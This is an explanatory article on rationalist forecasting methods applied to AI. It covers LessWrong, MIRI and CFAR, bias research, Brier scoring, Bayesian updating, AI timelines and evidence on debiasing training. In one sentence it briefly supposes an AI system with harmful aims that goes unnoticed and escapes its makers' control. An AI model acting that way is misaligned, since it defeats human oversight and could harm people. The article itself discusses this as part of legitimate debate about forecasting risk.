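# Rationalist methods for judging AI and the future: the case for and against

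## What is the rationalist approach, and why was it aimed at AI?

The rationalist community is a loose movement that grew up around LessWrong, an internet forum that the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It has no real connection with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz. Its members think that people can learn to judge uncertain questions better than they naturally do. They study common errors in human thinking, and they state their beliefs as probabilities, or credences, so that they can later check them against what happened. They have focused most on artificial intelligence, asking when machines will match or surpass human abilities and how much danger that will bring.

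### From the psychology of bias to LessWrong

The rationalist approach draws on the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in the early 1970s began to catalogue the mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that people use to judge probabilities. These shortcuts usually work well, but they also produce biases, which are errors in a predictable direction. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which subjects read short personality sketches of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some subjects were told that the group included 70 engineers, others that it included 30. The share of engineers is a base rate, which is how often something occurs in a class of comparable cases. Without a sketch, subjects used the base rate correctly and put the chance that an unknown member was an engineer at 70% or 30%. Then they read about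 Dick, a married man of thirty with no children, who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Nothing in the sketch indicated whether he was an engineer or a lawyer, yet both groups now put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's research institute in the early 2010s, opened his short book about superhuman AI, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013), with a plain account of what rationalists took from this research. In the chapter *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, he divided the study of rationality into a normative part, the laws of logic, probability and decision theory, and a descriptive part, the findings on how people really think. He defined a bias as a particular way of breaking one of those laws. He also distinguished epistemic rationality, forming true beliefs, from instrumental rationality, getting what one wants.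 Forecasts about AI belong to the epistemic side, though people make them in order to act.

Yudkowsky was concerned with AI before he wrote about rationality. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he set up a mailing list around 2001, grew frustrated with how its members reasoned, and tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence). He then withdrew to work on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he began teaching the skills he thought the work required, hoping to train people who could do it. In his essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he writes that after "years of bogging down" he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists",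 meaning that he stepped back from the problem to produce people fit to work on it.

The surviving documents fit this account. In *Two draft papers*, an email sent to several futurist mailing lists on 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) shared two chapters for a forthcoming book on global catastrophes. One dealt with AI as a risk to human survival, the other with the biases that distort people's judgement of such risks. Overcoming Bias, the group blog that Yudkowsky wrote with the economist Robin Hanson, opened only in November of that year. In February 2009 his posts there, which readers came to know as the Sequences, became the initial material for LessWrong. The forum was busiest between 2011 and 2013, when it peaked at more than 15,000 page views a day. Then many of its best-known writers left for their own blogs or for organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area.

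One of those organisations, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), taught in person. It ran about 60 residential workshops between 2012 and early 2020, each four and a half days long. Its president, Anna Salamon, wrote in CFAR's fundraising appeal of late 2025 that she had built it up at Yudkowsky's suggestion and that some 1,900 guests had attended its longer programmes. She also wrote that most of its donations in those years came from people worried about AI, many of whom gave because CFAR found recruits for MIRI. In December 2016 CFAR announced a focus on AI safety, arguing that such work was "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" than by a shortage of supporters. The workshops stopped in 2020 and resumed in November 2025.

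Agreement among rationalists about AI is weaker evidence than its breadth suggests, because Yudkowsky already believed AI was dangerous when he began to recruit. If a group had set out to reason well about everything and then found, to its surprise, that AI was dangerous, its conclusion would count as a fairly independent finding. Yudkowsky's belief could still be true, and a person who thinks a problem is urgent has good reason to want better thinkers working on it.

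### How to score a forecast

Rationalists insist on numbers partly because words hide disagreement. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts the case of the Bay of Pigs. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff put the invasion's chance of success at roughly 30%, and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report later said they had meant "not too good", but Kennedy seems to have taken the phrase to mean something more hopeful.

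Once a forecaster gives numbers, other people can check them. The most familiar check is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Most people are badly calibrated when they are very confident. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the published version of the bias chapter, cited an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa. Subjects gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. About 20 answers in 1,000 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did.

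Calibration alone is a low standard, however. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated if seven of them happen, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which seven to expect. She lacks resolution, the ability to separate the events that happen from those that do not.

The Brier score takes in both qualities. For each forecast, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and square it. The score is the average of those squares, so lower is better. Our forecaster's gap is 0.3 on each of the seven events that happened and 0.7 on each of the other three:

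(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21

A second forecaster said 90% for the seven events that happened and 20% for the three that did not:

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.2²) / 10 = (0.07 + 0.12) / 10 = 0.019

The second forecaster scores about eleven times better, but his calibration is slightly worse. Everything he called 90% likely happened and nothing he called 20% likely did, so he was underconfident in both sets of forecasts. The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the events were. That last term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both forecasters. The first has a calibration error of zero and a resolution of zero, for a score of 0.21. The second has a calibration error of 0.019 and a resolution of 0.21, the highest possible for these events, for a score of 0.019.

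Published scores are not always directly comparable, because two scales are in use. Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, the event and its absence, so it gives double the figures above for a yes-or-no question. Mellers and colleagues mix the two scales in their example of a forecaster who gave Syria's president a 60% chance of staying in power. They write out the two-outcome sum, but the scores they print, 0.16 if he stayed and 0.36 if he fell, are from the single-outcome version.

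Why square the gap? The simpler penalty, the gap itself, would pay people to exaggerate. Take a forecaster whose real credence in rain is 70%. Under the simple penalty, an honest report costs her 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average by her own lights, whereas a claim of certainty costs only 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. She does better by overstating her case. With squares the incentive reverses. An honest 70% has an expected score of 0.21, a report of 90% has 0.25, and a report of 100% has 0.30. Retreating to a cautious 50% costs her 0.25 as well. In general, if the real credence is q and the stated one is p, the expected Brier score is

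(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by issuing the forecast she believes. A forecaster with badly mistaken beliefs also gets his best expected score by reporting them honestly, but he still scores badly once the outcomes are known.

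The main alternative to the Brier score among strictly proper rules is the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its competitor Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice matters most for small probabilities, which are the subject of much of the argument about catastrophe. When CFAR summed up its new direction in 2016 as "Brier-boosting", a commenter on the announcement raised the problem of how the Brier score treats small probabilities. Suppose an event happens to which one person gave a chance of 1 in 100 and another a chance of 1 in a million. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.02, although the second mistake is far worse, while their logarithmic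 penalties are about 4.6 and 13.8.

### How to change one's mind by the right amount

A forecast is scored after the event. Before then, a forecaster uses Bayes' rule to revise it as evidence arrives. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The forecaster multiplies the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

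Someone who thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true gives it odds of 1 to 4. If she then learns something that is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, her odds should become 3 to 4, or about 43%. She should still think the claim a little more likely false than true, because her starting odds were so low. People who ignore the starting odds make the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did with Dick. Both groups read the same sketch, so the likelihood ratio was the same for both. Their odds that Dick was an engineer should therefore have differed by the ratio of their starting odds, (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, but the two groups gave practically the same answers.

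Another of their problems shows how poorly people weigh evidence by intuition, even when the starting odds are equal. An urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of one colour and one-third of the other. One person draws five balls, four red and one white, and a second person draws twenty, twelve red and eight white. The second person has better reason to think the urn is mostly red. Each red ball doubles the odds of that and each white ball halves them, so only the surplus of red over white matters. The first sample's surplus of three gives odds of 8 to 1, and the second's surplus of four gives 16 to 1. Most people choose the first sample, because 80% red looks more impressive than 60%.

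Anyone can calculate the likelihood ratio for draws from an urn, but nobody can calculate it for evidence about AI. A forecaster has to judge, for example, how much more likely a given advance in automated programming is if machines will surpass human researchers within ten years than if they will not, and two careful people may give different answers. Bayes' rule then keeps each person's later opinions consistent with their own inputs, but it doesn't show whether those inputs were any good.

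### Inside view, outside view and timelines

There are two broad ways to get the starting odds. Taking the inside view means reasoning about the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the foreseeable obstacles. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and finding a base rate from how similar cases turned out. Yudkowsky's chapter illustrates the difference with a study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, who asked psychology students near the end of year-long thesis projects when they would hand in their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted and 7 more than they had predicted for a case in which everything went as badly as possible. Each student was judging from her own plan, and a stranger who knew only how long last year's students had taken would probably have predicted better.

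For this reason, forecasting courses tend to put the outside view first. Mellers and colleagues trained volunteers in their forecasting tournaments to consider several reference classes, or sets of comparable cases, before looking at anything specific to the event. Using several matters because a case belongs to many classes, and their base rates can differ.

This problem is acute for advanced AI. One could look at how long earlier inventions took to spread, at earlier predictions by AI researchers, or at the few occasions when economic growth changed pace, and each comparison would point to a different date. One could also argue that nothing in the record resembles a machine able to improve its own design, and rely on the inside view instead. Hanson and Yudkowsky, the founders of Overcoming Bias, disagreed about this. Their collected debate on how AI would develop includes an early piece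 by Yudkowsky titled *The Weak Inside View*.

Rationalists use such reasoning to produce AI timelines. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. For example, a timeline might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070, with the remaining 20% spread over later dates and never. The early part of the curve often matters more than its midpoint, because a government that would ignore a median of 2040 might still want to prepare for a 10% chance by 2030. The stated ability matters as much as the dates. Winning mathematics competitions is a different milestone from being able to do any office job, and people who quote only a year often don't say which ability they mean. Yudkowsky once put a 90% probability on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, but by 2008 he was calling that timeline "complete gibberish".

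The yearly forecasts in a timeline all depend on whether and when a single event happens, so they mostly turn out right or wrong together. A scorer could give each one a Brier score, but would learn little more than from one well-chosen question.

### Why AI seemed to need all this

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter covers every kind of global catastrophe and uses AI, the subject of its companion chapter, as a recurring example. Its central point is that people learn about hazards from experience, and nobody has experienced extinction. He drew on flood research, quoting one researcher who described people living on flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience". They assume the worst flood they remember is the worst that can occur. Building a dam can increase average yearly damage, because it stops the small floods that kept people wary. If past hazards limit what people can imagine, they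 will underestimate a danger with no precedent.

Yudkowsky argued that people rely on fiction when they have no experience to draw on, an error he called generalising from fictional evidence. He cited an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Subjects who saw the wheel stop at 15 gave a median answer of 25%, and those who saw 65 gave 45%, although they knew that the number was random. Yudkowsky reasoned that a two-hour film must have a stronger effect. Journalists who mention *The Terminator* in an article about AI treat it rather like something that happened once and could happen again, even though they do not take it for prophecy.

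Detail also makes a story more believable, but each added detail makes a prediction less likely to come true. At a congress of professional forecasters in the early 1980s, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave significantly higher estimates, even though two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. The same weakness tends to make people overestimate the chance that every step in a long chain will go well, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several dangers will strike. If the events are independent, seven steps that each have a 90% chance of going well have only a 48% chance of all going well, and seven dangers of 10% each add up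 to a 52% chance that at least one strikes.

People who know little about a technology tend to judge both its benefits and its risks by one overall impression, good or bad. Yudkowsky admitted that when he first thought about such things, he expected more good from AI than from any other technology, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". His worries grew only after he had worked through the details.

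Muehlhauser explicitly applied the list to AI. In the chapter *Not Built to Think About AI*, he explained that his book on AI began with rationality because anyone who starts to think about the subject will "run straight into a thicket of common human failure modes". He expected people to find extinction caused by machines unbelievable because they had never experienced it, to trust an intelligent machine because they liked intelligence, and to be no more troubled by a hundred thousand deaths than by a hundred.

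This use of the research has a weakness, because knowing that a bias may have distorted a judgement often doesn't tell us in which direction. The absence of any past extinction should make people underrate the danger, as both men held, but a lifetime of films about murderous robots could make them overrate it. Muehlhauser wrote that people will overestimate the chance that AI turns out well, because a good outcome needs X, Y and Z all to happen, and underestimate the chance of disaster, because disaster can come about in many ways. This assumes the point in dispute, since a sceptic can say that disaster is the outcome that needs several things to happen: someone builds a very capable system, it has harmful aims, its makers fail to notice, it gets out of their control, and nobody can stop it. Which description is right depends on AI systems and the people who run them. Yudkowsky granted near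 the end of his chapter that psychology can't settle such questions, writing of how fast a machine's intelligence might grow that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve". The research on bias is a good reason to distrust one's first impression of AI, whether alarm or calm.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser numbered the steps, but the case for using rationalist methods on AI needs all of these:

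1. Questions about advanced AI give no timely feedback, so people cannot learn to answer them by trial and error.
2. Untrained intuition errs on such questions in known ways.
3. Training reduces those errors.
4. Explicit probabilities make judgements checkable, and let people combine them.
5. The gains carry over to questions that nobody can yet check.

Critics mostly accept the claims about feedback and intuition. The claim about feedback has perhaps grown weaker since 2008, because people can now regularly check predictions about intermediate progress, such as whether a model will reach a given test score by a given date. It still holds for the questions that worried Yudkowsky. Nobody will find out whether people can control a machine much more capable than they are until such a machine exists, and in his view a wrong answer might leave no one alive to learn from it.

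Some critics raise an old objection to explicit probabilities. They hold that a probability describes how often something happens in a series of cases, so a number for an event with no series is false precision. Mellers and colleagues trace doubts about giving probabilities to unique events back to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. They reply that every event is unique in some respect, and that whether it belongs to a series depends on how one defines the class. In the case of AI, people can also combine probabilities correctly before anyone has checked them. For example, if advanced AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, and disaster has a 10% chance of following if it does, multiplying the two gives a 4% chance of both.

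The whole case for applying these methods to AI depends on the carry-over premise, but the first premise makes it hard to test. If advanced AI gives no timely feedback, no one can directly observe whether trained people judge it better than untrained people do. Supporters have to argue indirectly that training helps on questions that resolve within a year, that distant questions call for the same skills, and that training should therefore help there too. Critics reject the claim that distant questions call for the same skills. They suspect that forecasters do well on short questions because they get frequent correction and plentiful base rates, which questions about advanced AI lack.

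All of this assumes that training has some effect, and critics doubt that too. Some go further and argue that rationalist reasoning makes people more confident without making them more accurate, or that a close-knit community would struggle to notice if it did. Yudkowsky's own evidence for training was modest. In Alpert and Raiffa's follow-up, subjects who got feedback and a long explanation of calibration cut their misses from 34% to 19%, but well-calibrated subjects would have missed 2%. Other errors hardly changed. In a mock negligence case about a flood, 57% of people who knew the flood had happened judged the city careless for not expecting it, as did 56% of a group clearly told to ignore that knowledge. Tversky and Kahneman had observed that psychologists who select candidates by interview stay confident in their choices even when they know research shows interviews are unreliable.

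Yudkowsky also thought that teaching people about biases could harm them. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to bias when they read arguments about gun control and affirmative action, because they knew more that they could use to argue against whatever they disliked. A student who learns a list of biases and looks for them only in other people's arguments gains more ways to do this. Yudkowsky therefore avoided discussing the research on calibration with anyone he had not first warned about this danger.

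## Does training reduce bias and improve forecasts?

The claim that training reduces errors of judgement is the easiest part of the rationalist case to test, and psychologists have tested such training, which they call debiasing, for more than forty years. Early attempts "met with little success", according to *Debiasing Decisions. Improved Decision Making With A Single Training Intervention* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), and researchers turned to changing people's incentives or the way they presented choices. Training has worked better since then, but how much better depends on what the trainers taught and how closely the test resembled the lesson. Rationalists want training to improve their judgement of difficult questions months or years later, when nobody is reminding them to be careful, and not just their scores on a quiz about biases.

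### In the classroom

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of classroom training, covering 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In a pooled analysis of 41 of the trials, trained students were less prone to biases than untrained ones (effect size g = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

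An effect size of this kind is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, an effect size of 0.26 would be a gain of about four points. A randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen untrained student about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the training had no effect.

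The true figure may be even lower. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high "risk of bias", which here means flaws in design or reporting that can skew a result. They also saw some risk that researchers had not published disappointing results. Both problems tend to inflate an average. Some errors seemed hard to reduce at all, including the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging by resemblance, as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did with Dick. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), a news article about the review, Swaryandini said that training on a range of biases had helped students most, and that people need proper feedback because they tend to remember only the times they were right.

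A longer course may achieve much more. Bishop, Feltz and Conway, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students who took a one-semester critical thinking class with 284 who took other introductory philosophy classes at the same university. The class taught five rules:

- Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect something more ordinary after an extreme result (regression to the mean).
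- Ignore costs that nobody can recover (sunk costs).
- Compare an option with the best alternative, not with doing nothing (opportunity costs).
- Don't expect chance to make up for a run of luck (the gambler's fallacy).

The teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that students usually proposed the rule themselves, then gave them a rhyme to remember it by, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses". For the rest of the semester, the teacher gave them harder cases, on subjects from capital punishment to exercise routines, without saying which rule applied. When students failed to apply a rule, the teacher reminded them that they had already agreed to it.

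Bishop and colleagues asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how much reason a short statement of facts gave them to accept a conclusion. On the sunk-cost question, the trained students' average fell from 5.4 to 1.4 over the semester, while the other students' average stayed at about 5.5. The effects on the causal, regression and opportunity-cost questions were also large, at 0.9 standard deviations or more. Only the ratings for the gambler's fallacy did not shift, probably because the question was too easy. Both groups already rated that argument at little more than 2 before the course. The trained students also went on accepting two reasonable arguments at nearly the same rate, so they had not simply learned to reject whatever they read, which is the misuse of bias training that Yudkowsky feared.

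Sixteen months later, 94 of the original 397 students answered new questions, and only 28 of them were from the critical thinking class. Those 28 still did better than the comparison group on the same four rules, averaging 2.3 against 5.0 on opportunity costs and 1.9 against 4.2 on sunk costs. On regression to the mean, the gap had shrunk from nearly three points to about one.

Few debiasing studies have found effects this large after even a few weeks, but there are reasons to think the true effects are smaller. One of the researchers taught the course and helped to run the tests, each bias had only one question per test, and the format never changed, so former students could have recognised what the teacher was looking for. Students also chose their own classes, but self-selection is a weaker explanation because both groups started with similar scores. The result is good evidence that a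 semester of practice teaches students to spot a few simple mistakes in a familiar kind of exercise. Bishop and colleagues chose short, partly familiar rules because these are easier to teach than something like Bayes' theorem, which rationalists rely on heavily.

### Does the lesson travel?

Most research on whether debiasing lasts has studied computer games about the typical errors of intelligence analysts. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for experiments in which researchers retested people at least two weeks after training or observed their behaviour in a realistic setting unlike the training. Twelve papers qualified, and eleven of them studied games or videos.

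Morewedge and colleagues ran two of the experiments, with 196 and 192 participants. The first used *Missing*, a game in which players are amateur detectives looking for a neighbour who has disappeared. The plot leads players into biased decisions. After each episode, experts explain the biases, show players how biased their own choices were, and set practice problems with immediate feedback. Other participants watched a video about the same biases. Both groups improved, but the players improved more and were still ahead eight weeks later. The second experiment used a different game and covered different biases. After twelve weeks, its players were ahead of the viewers on only one bias, the tendency to assume that other people think as we do.

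The other papers in the review report less consistent results. Rhodes and colleagues compared several games with a training video and found that, twelve weeks later, no game did better than the video. Participants who watched a video unrelated to bias also improved their scores by the eight-week test, so part of any before-and-after gain comes from taking the test twice. The training video taught the definitions of the biases better than the games did, but the games were generally better at reducing the biases. Aczel and colleagues trained people on a longer list of biases and, after four weeks, found no improvement on any single bias and only a slight gain on four statistical errors combined.

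Only one of the twelve papers measured transfer, meaning better decisions in a setting unlike the training. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) used *Missing* with graduate business students at HEC Paris. The school offered the game as free training. In a separate class, the students had to solve a case about a motor-racing team deciding whether to race, and nobody told them that the case was connected with the game. Racing has the better payoff unless the engine fails. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed before, and it looks inconclusive on its own. Students who compare it with a second graph, showing the races without a failure, can see that race day is so cold that the engine will almost certainly fail. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

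In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of the 108 students who had not yet played the training game chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. That is a 19% reduction, which matches the journal's abstract, though some copies of the paper say 29%. About 13 more students in every hundred avoided the mistake of racing if they had been trained, but most of the trained students still made it.

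The students chose their own training sessions, so this was not a randomised trial, and those who had played before the class scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 50 students who played within a day of the class, before or after, and who were presumably more alike. The gap was wider in this group, where 50.0% of those who had already played chose to race, against 85.7% of those who had not. It is harder to say how long the effect lasted. Of the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. That is nine points lower than among the untrained students, but the difference could easily be chance in a group that small.

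Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students who had benefited, but their main objection doesn't depend on that figure. They argued that players may have learned only to look for evidence against a hypothesis when someone gives them one to test. Confirmation bias also covers how people notice, interpret and remember things that suit a belief they already hold, and the racing case does not test for that. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life.

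In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested training on experts who estimate the risk of pandemics, wars and nuclear accidents for a European government, work that is close to the rationalists' own concerns. At a conference, 56 of these experts answered questionnaires before and after a 15-minute lecture on biases and a group exercise using the racing case. A group of 116 master's students did the same. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups, on questions about national risks as well as general ones. The study had no untrained group, so it can't separate the effect of training from that of practice. Participants also answered the second questionnaire straight after the lesson, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasted.

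The same study suggests that reading about biases may not be enough to reduce them. Nearly half of the analysts already knew something about the subject, compared with a tenth of the students, but people with such knowledge were no less biased at the outset once the researchers allowed for age, education and experience. How biased people thought they were, compared with others, was also unrelated to the confirmation bias they showed. Teaching by explanation alone is the cheapest kind of debiasing and, in most comparisons, the least effective. This is a problem for the rationalist movement, whose founding text is a long series of essays, but it supports the movement's later decision to run workshops.

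### An hour of training and a year of forecasts

Forecasting tournaments test something closer to what rationalists promise. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded a competition to predict world events. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock and their colleagues entered a team of volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, and used the contest to run experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for the first two years. The volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by the end of 2011, and could revise them until each question closed, after 102 days on average.

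The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none. The training took about 45 minutes at the start of the forecasting year, and volunteers could review it later. By the third year it had grown into a module called CHAMPS KNOW, after the initials of ten pieces of advice, which still took no more than an hour. The CHAMPS part, on probability, taught people to start from comparison classes and base rates, look for the right information, revise a forecast by as much as new evidence deserves, consult statistical models, study their past mistakes, and put their effort into questions where it would make a difference. The KNOW part, on politics, taught them to consider who the powerful players are, how norms and institutions limit them, what other perspectives there are, and which unlikely events could upset a forecast.

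Trained volunteers had better Brier scores than untrained volunteers in all four years, by about 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. These gains were between 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations of forecasters' scores, rather more than the average for classroom debiasing. They also lasted through tournaments of eight or nine months, in which volunteers forecast real events rather than answering a teacher's questions.

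The improvement was small in everyday terms. In the middle weeks of a question's life, untrained people working alone in the second year averaged 0.39 on the original Brier scale, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Trained people averaged 0.36. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster could score 0.39 by always assigning the actual outcome a probability of about 56%, and 0.36 by assigning it nearly 58%.

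Besides training, the Good Judgment Project tried putting some volunteers in teams that discussed the questions online. After the first year, it also gathered the 60 best forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams of twelve. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
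|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved the middle-period score by 0.03 for people working alone, while joining a team without probability training improved it by 0.07. Team members got some guidance on explaining their reasoning and usefully criticising each other's, so the team effect includes a little teaching. Among people in teams, training helped in the middle weeks but not in the first or the last. Perhaps good teammates point out the same mistakes that a course would.

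The superforecasters were far ahead of everyone else, but their lead is little evidence that training works. The project selected them from both trained and untrained volunteers because they had already done well, and then put them in teams together. People who cite superforecasters as evidence for an hour's course in probability are crediting the course with the effects of selection and teamwork. The results are, however, strong evidence that some people are better forecasters than others. If the superforecasters' first-year success had been mostly luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, and they did not.

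Practice is harder to separate from training, because trained people might have revised their forecasts more often or waited until they knew more. Mellers and colleagues checked for both, and training still made a difference. In the first three years, people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, whether or not they had been trained, but people who had taken part in an earlier tournament were not significantly more accurate than those who hadn't.

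The evidence is less clear on which part of the training worked. In the first year, some volunteers were instead taught to imagine scenarios and question assumptions. Mellers and colleagues found this lesson less effective than the one on probability across the whole year's data, but about equally effective among the more active forecasters. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. Those who ticked comparison classes were more accurate, but ticking the political advice was not linked to greater accuracy. The researchers could not assign people to use particular principles, so better forecasters may just have been more inclined to use base rates. Still, the finding on comparison classes fits the rationalists' advice to begin with the outside view.

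This is the best evidence that training improves judgement. The groups were large, the assignment was random and the questions were about real events. The volunteers were also more like the people who attend rationalist workshops than like the general public. In the first two years, 83% were men and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate education. But everyone in the tournament could see their scores as questions closed, usually within months. The table also shows that forecasts became much more accurate as the event approached. The scores of untrained people working alone improved from 0.46 in the first week to 0.26 in the last, a gain several times larger than any from training.

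### Practising calibration

Rationalists often train calibration on its own. Someone answers a long list of factual questions, states how sure she is of each answer, and then sees how often she was right at each level of confidence. If only 65% of the answers she was 80% sure of were correct, she learns to say 65% when she feels that sure.

In the classic experiments, published in 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had subjects answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of eleven sessions and discuss a summary of their results with an experimenter after each one. Most subjects were badly calibrated at first, and all of those improved substantially. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, so about two hours of work was enough. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. P. George Benson and Dilek Önkal later found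 a similarly sudden gain among people making forecasts, though it took one more session to appear.

Reports from business are encouraging too. Geologists at Royal Dutch Shell used to give a 40% chance of oil to sites where they found it less than 20% of the time. The company had them estimate the chances for old sites from its files, told them what the drillers had found, and brought their estimates into line with results. In 1997 the consultant Douglas Hubbard trained 16 analysts at a technology research firm and asked them for probabilities on 20 industry predictions that would come true or fail within five months. The analysts were almost perfectly calibrated, while 16 untrained clients of the firm were very overconfident. Hubbard sells such training. He also compared analysts with their customers instead of dividing one group at random, so the result may partly reflect differences in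 how well the two groups knew the industry.

Calibration probably improves so quickly with training because a person can improve it without learning anything about the world. She only has to notice that she is overconfident and lower her probabilities. Feedback can teach her this in an afternoon, but it won't improve her resolution. The Good Judgment Project's training improved both, and its volunteers were using base rates and evidence to reason about particular cases as well as adjusting their confidence. Better calibration on trivia might lead someone forecasting advanced AI to give wider and more honest ranges of dates, but there is little reason to think it would help her decide whether the middle of the range should be 2035 or 2060.

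### Have rationalists become less biased?

In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR researcher Dan Keys tried to find out how the organization's workshops affected people by comparing participants' survey answers from shortly before a four-day workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 took the second. The study had no control group because CFAR thought it too expensive to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year.

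Participants said they were somewhat happier and more satisfied with their work. They also reported finding a useful new technique for thinking or living every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before the workshop. Keys acknowledged that these answers might reflect a wish to please, ordinary change over a year, or people signing up for workshops when their lives are going unusually badly. The study did not focus on people's beliefs about the world.

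It did include short tests of four reasoning errors, one of which was poor calibration. So that no one would benefit from seeing a question twice, Keys gave each test to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half a year after it. Keys found no significant change on any of the four. Before the workshop, participants had shown no significant bias in calibration, anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number) or framing (being swayed by wording), so any bias the workshop could have reduced was too small to detect in a sample of this size.

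The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she is not, married Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, since they don't know whether Anne is married. The share who got this right was 34% before the workshop and 43% a year after it. With about 60 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

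These results don't support the claim that the workshops reduced bias, but they don't rule it out. Even if the workshops had worked as well as the average lesson in Swaryandini and colleagues' review, a comparison of two groups of 60 would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a significant effect. CFAR had also run a small randomised trial in 2012, in which the people it admitted later reported more emotional stability and more confidence in their ability to solve problems. Its staff considered the trial too small to reveal much. They had also tried to score participants' reasoning in interviews about intellectual topics, but dropped the measure because the scores were unreliable. No one has shown by experiment that CFAR's workshops make people's beliefs more accurate.

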